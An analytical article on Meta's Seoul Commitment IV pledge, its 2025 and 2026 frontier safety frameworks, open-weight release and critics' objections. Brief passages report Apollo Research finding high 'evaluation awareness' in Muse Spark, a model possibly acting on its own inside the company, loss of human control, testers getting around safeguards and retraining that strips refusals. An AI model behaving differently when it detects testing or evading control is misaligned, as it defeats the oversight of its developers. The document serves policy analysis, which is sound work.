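# Meta's Seoul pledge to stop developing or withhold AI models that are too risky

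## What Meta promised in Seoul and the stopping rule it wrote

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary promises about how companies build and release their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The fourth, Commitment IV, goes furthest, because signatories agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below limits they set in advance. Meta turned this promise into a stopping rule in a February 2025 safety policy and rewrote the rule in April 2026.

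Unlike most of the large American signatories, Meta published the weights of its leading models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Once they are published, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Meta cannot take those copies back, so it can only keep a promise to withhold a dangerous model by acting before publication.

### The Seoul commitments

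Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government published the companies' promises on the opening day as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. More had joined by February 2025. The commitments apply to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models.

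No regulator enforces the commitments, and they set no penalty for a company that breaks them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Commitment IV depends on the thresholds that each company sets for itself under Commitment II. A threshold is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The company should seek input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it arrived at the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. But because the company makes the final choice, two signatories could both fully comply with Commitment IV and stop at very different points.

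Commitment IV has three clauses. Under the first, each company is to set out explicit processes for what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. Under the second, those processes may allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after it applies its safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. A model that would be very dangerous without safeguards can therefore still be developed and deployed if the company judges that its safeguards are sufficient.

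In the final clause, the companies commit "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards are not good enough. Taken strictly, this adds little to the previous condition, which already requires a company to stop if it cannot get risk below the threshold. The main difference is the stronger wording, since the companies "intend" to follow the processes but "commit" not to develop or deploy the model. The clause also covers development, so a company that kept a model in-house and continued to train it would break the promise.

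### Meta's framework of February 2025

On 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, Meta (2025) introduced its Frontier AI Framework, written to meet the Seoul commitments. In the central sentence on stopping, Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical level of risk and the company cannot mitigate that risk. The rest of the framework determines when that sentence applies.

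Meta built its thresholds around outcomes. It started from a list of catastrophes to prevent and worked back to threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to cause one. Meta reasoned that model capabilities will keep changing, while the outcomes people want to avoid will change much less. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular skill.

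The 2025 framework covers two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, with three catastrophic outcomes in each. The cyber outcomes are automated break-ins at well-defended companies, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws, and fraud on a very large scale. The chemical and biological outcomes concern the spread or development of weapons, and differ by the severity of the weapon and the skill of the people seeking it. Meta included only outcomes that were plausible enough for it to simulate part of the path to them, catastrophic in scale, not achievable with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once under way. The last requirement excludes slow-building harms.

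Two terms separate the levels of risk. "Uplift" is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. Where needed, Meta would measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with a control group that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. "Uniquely enable" is a far more demanding test, which a model meets only if the threat scenario would not occur without that model.

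| Level and label | When it applies | Who has access | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: "stop development" | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Pauses development and follows steps a to d |
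| High: "do not release" | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario in full | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft | Adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate: "release" | The model gives no significant uplift | Depends on the release plan | Chooses safeguards to suit the test results and the release plan |

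Meta applies Commitment IV at its two upper risk levels. It will not deploy a model rated "high," and it will also stop developing one rated "critical." The levels have no numerical thresholds because, Meta wrote, the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough for definitive measures of uplift. Instead, experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the result. Critics have objected to both the tests and the people who apply them.

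At the critical level Meta does not go straight to a permanent halt. It pauses while it works through four steps:

- **a.** Add safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, as far as possible.
- **b.** Run a threat-modelling exercise, in which experts look for any other barrier that still stands between the model and the catastrophe.
- **c.** If there is one, write it into the framework as a new threat scenario, test the model again and assign it to the appropriate level.
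- **d.** If there is none, keep looking for safeguards, and do not develop the model further until adequate ones have turned up.

Meta does not make clear what a halt forbids. It defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release. But fine-tuning, a round of further training on selected examples, is also one of the safeguards Meta lists, and steps b and c call for more evaluation. If Meta stopped all development as it defines the term, it could not carry out its own procedure. The sensible reading is that work to make the model more capable stops and work to make it safer continues, though Meta's text does not make that distinction.

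The phrase about the planned deployment means that Meta judges a model's risk in the form in which it intends to release it. A model could be critical if Meta planned to publish its weights, but fall below that level if Meta planned to run it only inside its own products, behind filters that users cannot remove. Changing the release plan is therefore one way to lower a model's risk below the critical level, and Meta can do this before reaching step b.

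### A worked example: breaking into a company network

Suppose tests show that a model in training can carry out one of the threat scenarios in Meta's 2025 framework. Without human help, it can break into a company network that has fully updated software and follows best security practice, move through the system, find valuable data and take it out. It can do this quickly or for much less than criminals charge for the same service.

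The first sign would come from an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Meta tests the checkpoint for the skills that the scenario needs, such as solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. If the skills are missing, training continues. In this example they are present, so Meta tests the scenario itself and gives the model tools like those a real attacker might add.

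Even if the model succeeded in those tests, Meta would classify it as critical only if it also decided that the attack could not happen without this particular model. If criminals could already carry out the same attack with another company's model, this one would not uniquely enable it. It might even count as moderate, because Meta also measures uplift against existing AI models. Suppose, then, that no other available tool could enable the attack.

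Meta now pauses development and limits access to a few experts. Under step a, it might train the model to refuse requests for attacks, filter users' requests, block access from some countries or release the model in stages. How well these safeguards work depends on the release plan. Filters work on Meta's servers, but people who download open weights can run the model without them and can try to train away the refusals. If the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate for the planned release, the pause ends and Meta can release the model.

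If they do not, Meta looks for remaining barriers. Step b is needed because a threat scenario covers only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model might complete the scenario and still fail to cause the catastrophe. In this example, little of the path remains after the scenario, which is close to a longer description of the outcome Meta wants to prevent, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Experts might still point to something the simulation left out, such as a security team that notices the intruder and shuts it out.

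Meta would then add that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario and test the model against it. If the model fails, Meta can lower its rating to "high" under the revised framework. Training can then resume, but Meta still cannot release the model, because release requires a moderate rating. If the experts find no remaining barrier, step d applies and the model keeps its current rating. The halt has no time limit and ends when Meta decides it has identified adequate safeguards.

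The halt also applies to only one model. Meta wrote no rule in 2025 about whether it could start training a successor by similar methods while the first model was halted. It would have to start a new assessment for the successor.

Step c lets Meta respond to a model that crosses a threshold by revising the document that contains the threshold. This is reasonable if the tests missed a real obstacle, because the model is then less dangerous than it seemed and a rule that ignored the obstacle would stop work unnecessarily. But Commitment IV refers to thresholds that a company has defined beforehand, and a scenario that Meta adds after seeing the test results fits that description poorly.

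### The revisions of 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the policy under a new name. Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on its new model Muse Spark. Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said its standards apply to both open and closed models. The announcement did not mention that the label on the critical level had changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The framework's change log lists that change and another at the high level, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

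Meta changed the introductory sentence on critical risk to match. In 2025 it wrote that it would stop development and carry out the measures in its table of thresholds, but in 2026 it promised only the measures.

Those measures still contain a duty to stop, now written as a condition Meta must meet to continue. In the table, Meta allows itself to proceed with developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". The explanation below the table says more exactly that Meta will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also concedes there that the tight control of weights needed for a critical model is incompatible with active development, since developers have to work with the model. The later section on implementation adds many rules about testing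 and deployment, but no separate rule for halting development.

The condition is stricter than the old rule in one respect. Under step d, Meta could resume once it had identified adequate safeguards, while in 2026 it must also have put them in place and checked that they work. Meta has removed steps a to d, which had allowed it to add a scenario and move the model down a level. It has also removed the automatic pause, which in 2025 was triggered even if a model only appeared to uniquely enable a scenario.

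Meta also changed the wording of its tests, replacing "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard. It defines the new phrase as being "a material factor in a given outcome". A model can meet this much lower bar even if other models could do the same harm. A model is now high-risk if its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It is critical if its continued development could do so, for instance because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own inside the company. Meta kept "uniquely enable" in an alternative test, under which a model is also critical if its deployment would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

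Meta also changed the baseline for some comparisons. In 2025 it compared the cost of an automated break-in with the price of criminal services on the black market. In 2026 it compares the cost and time with what attackers could manage without frontier AI. Meta's model therefore no longer seems harmless on that measure just because a rival's model exists, although Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models.

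The network example has a different result under these rules. Meta now gives some numbers, starting with simple hacking puzzles. A model that solves at least 75% of them in any one category, with ten tries at each, is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. Meta would rate the model "high" outright if, for example, it then got through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. At that level Meta restricts deployment but lets development continue. The model in the example would become critical only if developing it further could itself contribute to an attack, or if it met the older test of uniqueness and no safeguard was sufficient.

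The new label at the high level matters less, because the 2025 rule also let Meta release a high-risk model once safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. More depends on what Meta accepts as proof that the risk has fallen that far. Its one example, for biological weapons, uses a set of test questions called BioTIER. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may set a higher standard for a more capable model or a riskier deployment.

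The most substantial addition is a third domain, loss of control. Meta uses the term for a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world. For now, Meta focuses on two ways this could begin: developers might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor what it does in operation. Meta considers such failures about as likely with a model it uses only internally as with one it releases. A rule that applied only to release would not cover failures in internal models, so the condition on development matters more than it did in 2025.

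Meta named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide, whereas in 2025 it had referred to "a leadership team". Meta also promised to justify each change to the framework in the change log. The log for April 2026 describes what changed at the critical level but gives no reason. The Seoul signatories had agreed that their approaches could evolve as long as they published the changes and the reasons for them.

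In October 2026 Meta cited a later document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. That month it still graded models as "high" or "moderate or lower", according to Pogorelec's (2026) account of its Muse Wonder model card, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

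## Meta's case that it can publish weights and keep the promise

Commitment IV does not mention weights, so a company can publish them without breaking the promise as long as the risk stays below its thresholds. Meta's case for doing both is spread across its frameworks, its safety reports and the public statements of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two of the arguments concern the promise itself. Meta tests each model according to how it plans to release it, and judges the model by the risk it adds to what people can already do. Meta also argues that openness lets outsiders check models and that concentrated control of AI is dangerous, but those would be reasons to publish weights even without the Seoul pledge.

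### One model, two release plans

Under Meta's 2026 framework, an open release of a model's weights has to pass its own tests. It is one of five plans, alongside use by Meta's staff, access for a few vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, and a closed release in Meta's products. Meta's staff set out the plan for each frontier model, and the plan determines what kind of attacker they have to assume. If the model will run on Meta's servers, testers imitate someone who can only send it requests and try to trick it. If the model will be downloadable, they also consider people who retrain it. Meta therefore promises to give such a model extra training in the dangerous subjects itself, to estimate how capable others could make it.

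Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, depended on how it planned to release the model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model without safeguards was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta planned to run it only inside its chatbot, Meta AI. It added a system that refuses dangerous requests, and others that deter persistent misuse and look for worrying patterns in users' requests over time. The finished system scored 98% on the BioTIER refusal test, above the 80% minimum in Meta's example. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower. It did not test what would happen if someone retrained Muse Spark to do harm, because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

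Now suppose that Meta had planned to publish the same weights. The model's capabilities would be identical, but Meta would lose its filters, could no longer see how people used the model, and would have to test retrained copies. It would also have to update its safety report, because its framework lists a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires an update. And it might have to finish its assessment of entirely new biological weapons, having postponed that work until a later deployment called for it. If the retrained copies could still contribute substantially to an attack, the risk would stay high and Meta could not publish the weights, even though the same model would pass under the first plan.

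Meta's critics doubt that any safeguard survives retraining. Even if they are right, Meta can keep its promise. Its rule would then forbid open release of every model that is high-risk without safeguards, and Meta could host those models itself and publish the weights of the rest.

This is Meta's most direct answer to Commitment IV, which concerns whether risk stays below the threshold after safeguards, because the available safeguards depend on how a model is released. The idea also has support outside the industry. *Beyond the binary*, a proposal for tiered release from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends that companies decide how open a model should be based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, not on ideology or precedent.

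The argument gives weaker support to Meta's promise to stop developing models that are too risky. Under the 2025 rule, a safer release plan could also lift a halt on development. In 2026 Meta partly closed this gap with a separate test for continued development, which applies regardless of the release plan.

### The risk a model adds

Marginal risk is the difference between the harm people could do with a new model and the harm they could do without it. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk, even if both could help cause a catastrophe. Withholding it would deny honest users a tool and stop few attackers. Meta wrote this reasoning into its 2025 definitions of uplift and "uniquely enable", and into its requirement that each catastrophe be "net new", meaning impossible with existing tools.

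Meta used the argument in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, a small model whose weights it published. In the model card, reproduced in *Muse Glimmer 30B* by the software company Unsloth, Meta compared it with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger open model from China. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six chemical and biological tests, for example 37% against 48% on a test of practical virology. Meta took this as a sign that the model was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Independent scores for general ability are consistent with this. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points, compared with 36 for Kimi K2.5 and 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, two models that people could already download.

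The objection is that the baseline for judging a new model rises as every company's models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained attacker has a 1% chance of making a weapon using textbooks and the internet, and that each company withholds any model that raises the chance by five percentage points or more. One company publishes a model that raises it to 3%. The next company's model raises it to 5%, but the company compares it with the first model and publishes it too, because it adds only two points. After five such releases the chance is 11%, and no company has crossed its limit. Open weights make this worse, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models to bring the baseline back down. The baseline can also rise fast, since open models catch up with closed ones within a few months, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

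Meta's best reply is to keep the baseline fixed. In April 2026 it rewrote the "net new" test so that the baseline is what people could do with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". If the companies in the example did the same, they would all measure from 1%, and the third model, at 7%, would cross the limit. Meta uses this test to decide which catastrophes its framework covers, not to rate a given model. But the test it adopted for rating models in the same revision, "substantially contribute", does not depend on what rivals' models can do either.

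There is some evidence that Meta applies the stricter reading. It tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles that normally stop people from making and using weapons. One of the open models scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats (56% against 50%), equalled it on carrying out an attack (92%) and scored lower on chemical threats (53% against 67%). The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis also judged that Muse Spark lagged two open models of the same period, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Meta could fairly have used a strict marginal calculation to rate Muse Spark "moderate", but it chose "high". This evidence is not strong, because the other two open models did much worse on Meta's tests, and the rating made little difference to Meta, which had planned a hosted release anyway.

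With a fixed baseline, Meta may have to withhold a model while an equally dangerous one remains available elsewhere, which is the problem the marginal argument was meant to solve. Perhaps for that reason, Meta has not entirely given up the moving baseline. Its uplift studies still use it, and the case for Muse Glimmer relied partly on comparison with other open models, although Meta also ran its tests of practical obstacles and rated the result moderate or lower.

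Commitment IV does not rule out either baseline, but it refers to thresholds set in advance. A limit that shifts whenever a competitor publishes a better model is hard to describe as set in advance, so the marginal-risk argument supports the promise only if the baseline is fixed.

### Inspection by outsiders

Meta has long argued that outsiders can examine a published model. In 2025 it wrote that sharing weights builds understanding and trust by showing how a model works, and lets the wider community assess the model independently. It said this would make its models safer over time and improve everyone's methods of measuring risk. The argument has merit, because a researcher with the weights can retrain the model, study its internal workings and repeat another team's test on exactly the same version, whereas a hosted system may change from week to week.

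Under Commitment IV, Meta has to decide whether a risk is tolerable before it publishes a model, but most of this scrutiny comes afterwards. Outsiders who discover a dangerous ability in a published model can help Meta design better tests for the next one, but Meta can no longer withhold the one they examined.

Meta can also get outside scrutiny while keeping the weights private. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, examined Muse Spark and found the highest rate it had seen of "evaluation awareness", a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Another outside team found a few ways around the safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before launch. Meta's wording has moved in this direction too. In 2025 it said it intended to keep releasing models openly. In 2026 it dropped that sentence and promised a safety report for every frontier release, open or closed.

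### Concentrated control as a danger

Zuckerberg's main argument for openness has always been about power. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, he published a letter in favour of open-source AI, the usual industry term for models with published weights. Time reported that he called most of the safety concerns unfounded and wrote that openness would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". But according to Fortune (2025), he said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open-source AI after its capabilities changed significantly.

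He repeated the caution in July 2025, writing in a letter on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In June 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, linked this caution more concretely to safety testing. Wang said that the old open approach no longer suited Meta's most advanced models, and that Meta had kept Muse Spark closed after early training revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, Particle.news' summary of his interview with Bloomberg. Wang's account matters more than most because, under the 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer is one of the two people who decide.

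On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg set out the argument about power at length in a Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems and all become more secure. He argued that governments and other defenders would have more computing power than criminals, so they could get more out of the same models, and that they would sometimes have better models. As an example he cited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

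Zuckerberg was less certain about biology. He called for humility because there are few precedents, and noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale. He would put more effort into controlling physical materials than knowledge, and would adjust the strategy if harmful examples appeared. That approach is reasonable for a hosted service, but it fits poorly with a promise to set thresholds in advance, and the adjustment would come too late for weights already published.

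Later in the essay he acknowledged that releasing capable models carries risks but wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, even if they did so in the name of responsibility and safety. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. In a September interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised labs that train more advanced models without releasing them.

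This is a serious argument for openness, because holding a model back also has a downside, which Commitment IV leaves out. But it does not show that any particular model is below a risk threshold, and it is in tension with the promise. Meta's rule for a high-risk model without adequate safeguards is to keep it inside the company, which is close to what Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous scenario. A company could avoid that scenario by not developing the model at all, as the last clause of Commitment IV requires in extreme cases. Zuckerberg's essay makes that option unattractive too, because he argued that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to this "will inherently fall behind".

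Meta could partly avoid this problem by hosting a model instead of publishing its weights. It can still give billions of people free access, and Zuckerberg told the same September interviewer that not everything Meta does is open source. Hosting spreads the benefits widely but lets Meta decide who may use the model and for what, which it can't do once people have downloaded a copy.

The part of the essay most relevant to Commitment IV is about governance. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. Meta's framework had previously left those judgements to two executives, with only general oversight from the board. He did not describe a similar power for the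 board over whether Meta continues developing a model.

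## The critics' case that the rule is too loose and published weights cannot be recalled

Meta can reverse a decision to release a model only if it hosts the model, whether two executives or the whole board approved the release. It can patch a hosted model, watch how people use it, block an account or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies on other people's computers. If Meta underestimates a model's risk, it can therefore correct the mistake once someone notices, but only if it has not published the weights.

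Critics mainly argue against open weights on the grounds that published weights cannot be recalled. They also say the stopping rule leaves Meta too much room to decide that a model is safe enough.

### Permanent mistakes

The International AI Safety Report warns that once a model's weights are published, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" (quoted at the start of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*). A company releasing an open model therefore has to meet Commitment IV in full before release, because it cannot recall the weights to fix a failure afterwards.

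Mistakes also accumulate. If each release has a 5% chance of being a dangerous model that the company wrongly cleared, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten releases is about 40%. A company that hosts its models may have to deal with a dangerous one for weeks or months, but if it publishes them, every dangerous model it wrongly cleared stays available.

A published model can also become more dangerous after release, as people build better tools around it. In 2025 Meta said it would test models with the tools that attackers might use in "the current ecosystem", which leaves out tools that nobody has built yet. It also said it might re-evaluate models after revising its framework. But if a model's rating got worse, Meta could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Meta listed better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for further research.

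A company should therefore want a wider margin of safety before publishing a model than before hosting one. Meta does test open releases more rigorously, but they have to meet the same risk level as hosted models.

One partial remedy is to host a model first and publish its weights later. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot then published the weights. The delay gave outsiders time to find a problem while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, but the decision was still up to Moonshot.

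Stronger refusals would not have solved the problem for long, because people can remove safeguards that developers add to an open model through training.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising reply to the critics is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for anyone to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

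A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. In the strict version of the filter, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In the milder version, they added a second check in the last phase of training, using a small language model to pick out harmless documents to keep, and dropped only about 5% of the documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

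The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in other subjects. The researchers then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

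This is good evidence that developers can build a safeguard into the weights themselves. But the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could answer half the questions on a standard test of this knowledge. The test covered facts but not planning or tool use, which an attacker would also want from a model. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more.

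The filtered models could also still use dangerous information, answering well when the researchers supplied the summary of a relevant scientific paper with the question. Another safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could explain the document to a beginner and work out what to do next.

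Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

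Moonshot's figures come from a single in-house test and don't cover what the released model could do if someone retrained it. They also don't establish that 81% is safe. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it put a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with another company's model as the baseline.

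Kimi K3 may have been an accidental version of the same experiment. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested this as one possible reason K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. If so, the weakness did not last, because K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high after three months and a lot more training, despite Moonshot's deliberate cuts.

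Meta would also have to filter the data before training starts. If early tests show that a partly trained model is dangerous, the model has already learned the material, and Meta would have to restart training to leave it out. None of the safeguards Meta gave as examples in 2025 reliably removes knowledge from weights that people can download. O'Brien and colleagues cite Meta among the developers that had mentioned filtering harmful training data without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

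### Objections to the thresholds

Early critics of the February 2025 framework doubted that Meta would ever have to stop developing a model, even one it meant to host. The duty to stop covered only risks that Meta could not mitigate. Meta could say it was able to mitigate a risk by narrowing the release plan, for instance to a few vetted customers, or by adding a very severe safeguard, such as refusing every question about biology. It could then continue development, even if these limits would make the model much less useful. On this reading, Meta in effect promised only to keep the weights of a dangerous model private and to protect a hosted one reasonably well against misuse.

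The criticism is persuasive for the 2025 text, because a promise to stop has little force if the company can continue once it thinks of a safeguard that would work. Continuing on that basis would not in itself break Commitment IV, which lets a company proceed while the remaining risk stays below its threshold. Meta addressed much of this problem in April 2026, when it required safeguards for a critical model to be in place and validated before development continues.

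Critics also thought that Meta had set the cyber thresholds very high. In one scenario, the model has to find and exploit software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more. Kimi K3 is an example of what a model can do well below that level. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had initial access. But the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, while the scenarios in Meta's framework involve well-protected targets.

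Meta could still have rated such a model "high" if it gave attackers significant uplift, but it would have had no duty to stop developing it. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent catastrophes rather than spread its efforts across many theoretical risks. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves a lot of serious crime below the level at which Meta would stop development.

The lower levels depend largely on what counts as "significant" uplift. Meta gave no figure for this in 2025, nor for the earlier check on whether a model is skilled enough to need closer testing. Its reason, that the science of evaluation was too immature, is fair, because an arbitrary number could lead Meta to hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. But Meta could have described in advance a result that would change its decision, such as beginners with the model completing a laboratory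 procedure twice as often as beginners without it. Without such a criterion, even an outsider who saw every test result could not tell whether Meta had followed its own rule. Meta has since added a few figures, so the objection is weaker against the 2026 version.

Outsiders could not see the full threat scenarios either. Meta withheld the detailed steps because it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security. This is a good reason not to publish a plan of attack, but Meta could still show the steps to an independent auditor.

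Other companies' policies have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Meta could therefore have been much more specific without waiting for the science to improve.

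The vagueness matters more because Meta's own executives interpret the rule, and in 2025 Meta promised to involve outside experts only "where appropriate". For every model below the critical level, Meta also planned to consider benefits as well as risks, though it acknowledged that estimating benefits involves some subjective judgement. It argued that considering both would help it choose safeguards that reduce serious risks while keeping the benefits. Meta's ban on releasing high-risk models should limit how much the benefits can count, but the executives who want to release a model also decide whether it is high-risk.

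The same worry applies to the step that let Meta write a new scenario and move a critical model down a level. A critical rating sent Meta looking for grounds to lower it, and there is nearly always some further obstacle between a computer program and a mass-casualty attack, though that obstacle may be a real barrier, as Meta argued. Meta could have answered most of this objection by letting an outside panel reject new scenarios, but it removed the step in 2026 instead.

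The last objection is to Meta's 2025 promise to protect the weights of a critical model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The feasibility condition is reasonable, because no company can guarantee that it will keep out every state-backed hacker. Critics read the commercial condition as a promise to protect the model when that suits Meta's business. Meta's list of definitions does not include "commercially practicable", and its promise on high-risk models has no such condition, so on paper the commitment was firmer for the less dangerous models. If weights are stolen, Meta cannot recall them, just as it cannot recall published weights.

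### What the graders found

Two nonprofit organisations have graded Meta's safety policies. The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, runs the Seoul Tracker, a public report card that assesses the sixteen original signatories on five components of the Seoul promise. In February 2025, about two weeks after Meta published its framework, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The announcement did not include Meta's letter grade or the components it had missed. The grade remains unconfirmed, but it was no higher than a B-.

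The Midas Project gave some general reasons, including that all the companies' thresholds were vague and incomplete. It gave credit for policies that address biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously and models that hide their real aims, and named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples. Meta's framework did not yet have a domain for models that act autonomously.

The tracker mainly measures published policies. Its author described it as one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where evidence existed, as carried out. The framework was two weeks old when it was graded in February, so there could be little evidence of how it was carried out. The February grades also don't cover Meta's revision of April 2026.

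The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also grades companies' conduct. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They gave Meta a D+ overall, which put it fourth.

| Area | Main evidence | Meta | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk | C- | B- |
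| Risk assessment | Tests by the company and outsiders, rewards for finding flaws | D+ | C+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing policy and record | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | Disclosures, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | D+ | B+ |
| Current harms | Safety test scores, privacy, incidents, protection of safeguards against retraining | D- | B- |
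| Existential safety | Strategy, internal monitoring and research on extreme risks | F | D+ |
| Overall | All six areas | D+ | C+ |

Meta got its best grade for its written policy and did worse in areas that depend more on what the company does. But the panel was not grading Meta's compliance with Commitment IV. The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators under information sharing, and the current-harms grade covers subjects as varied as user privacy and military use. The indicators also reflect the institute's own view of what companies should do, including whether a company took part in the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

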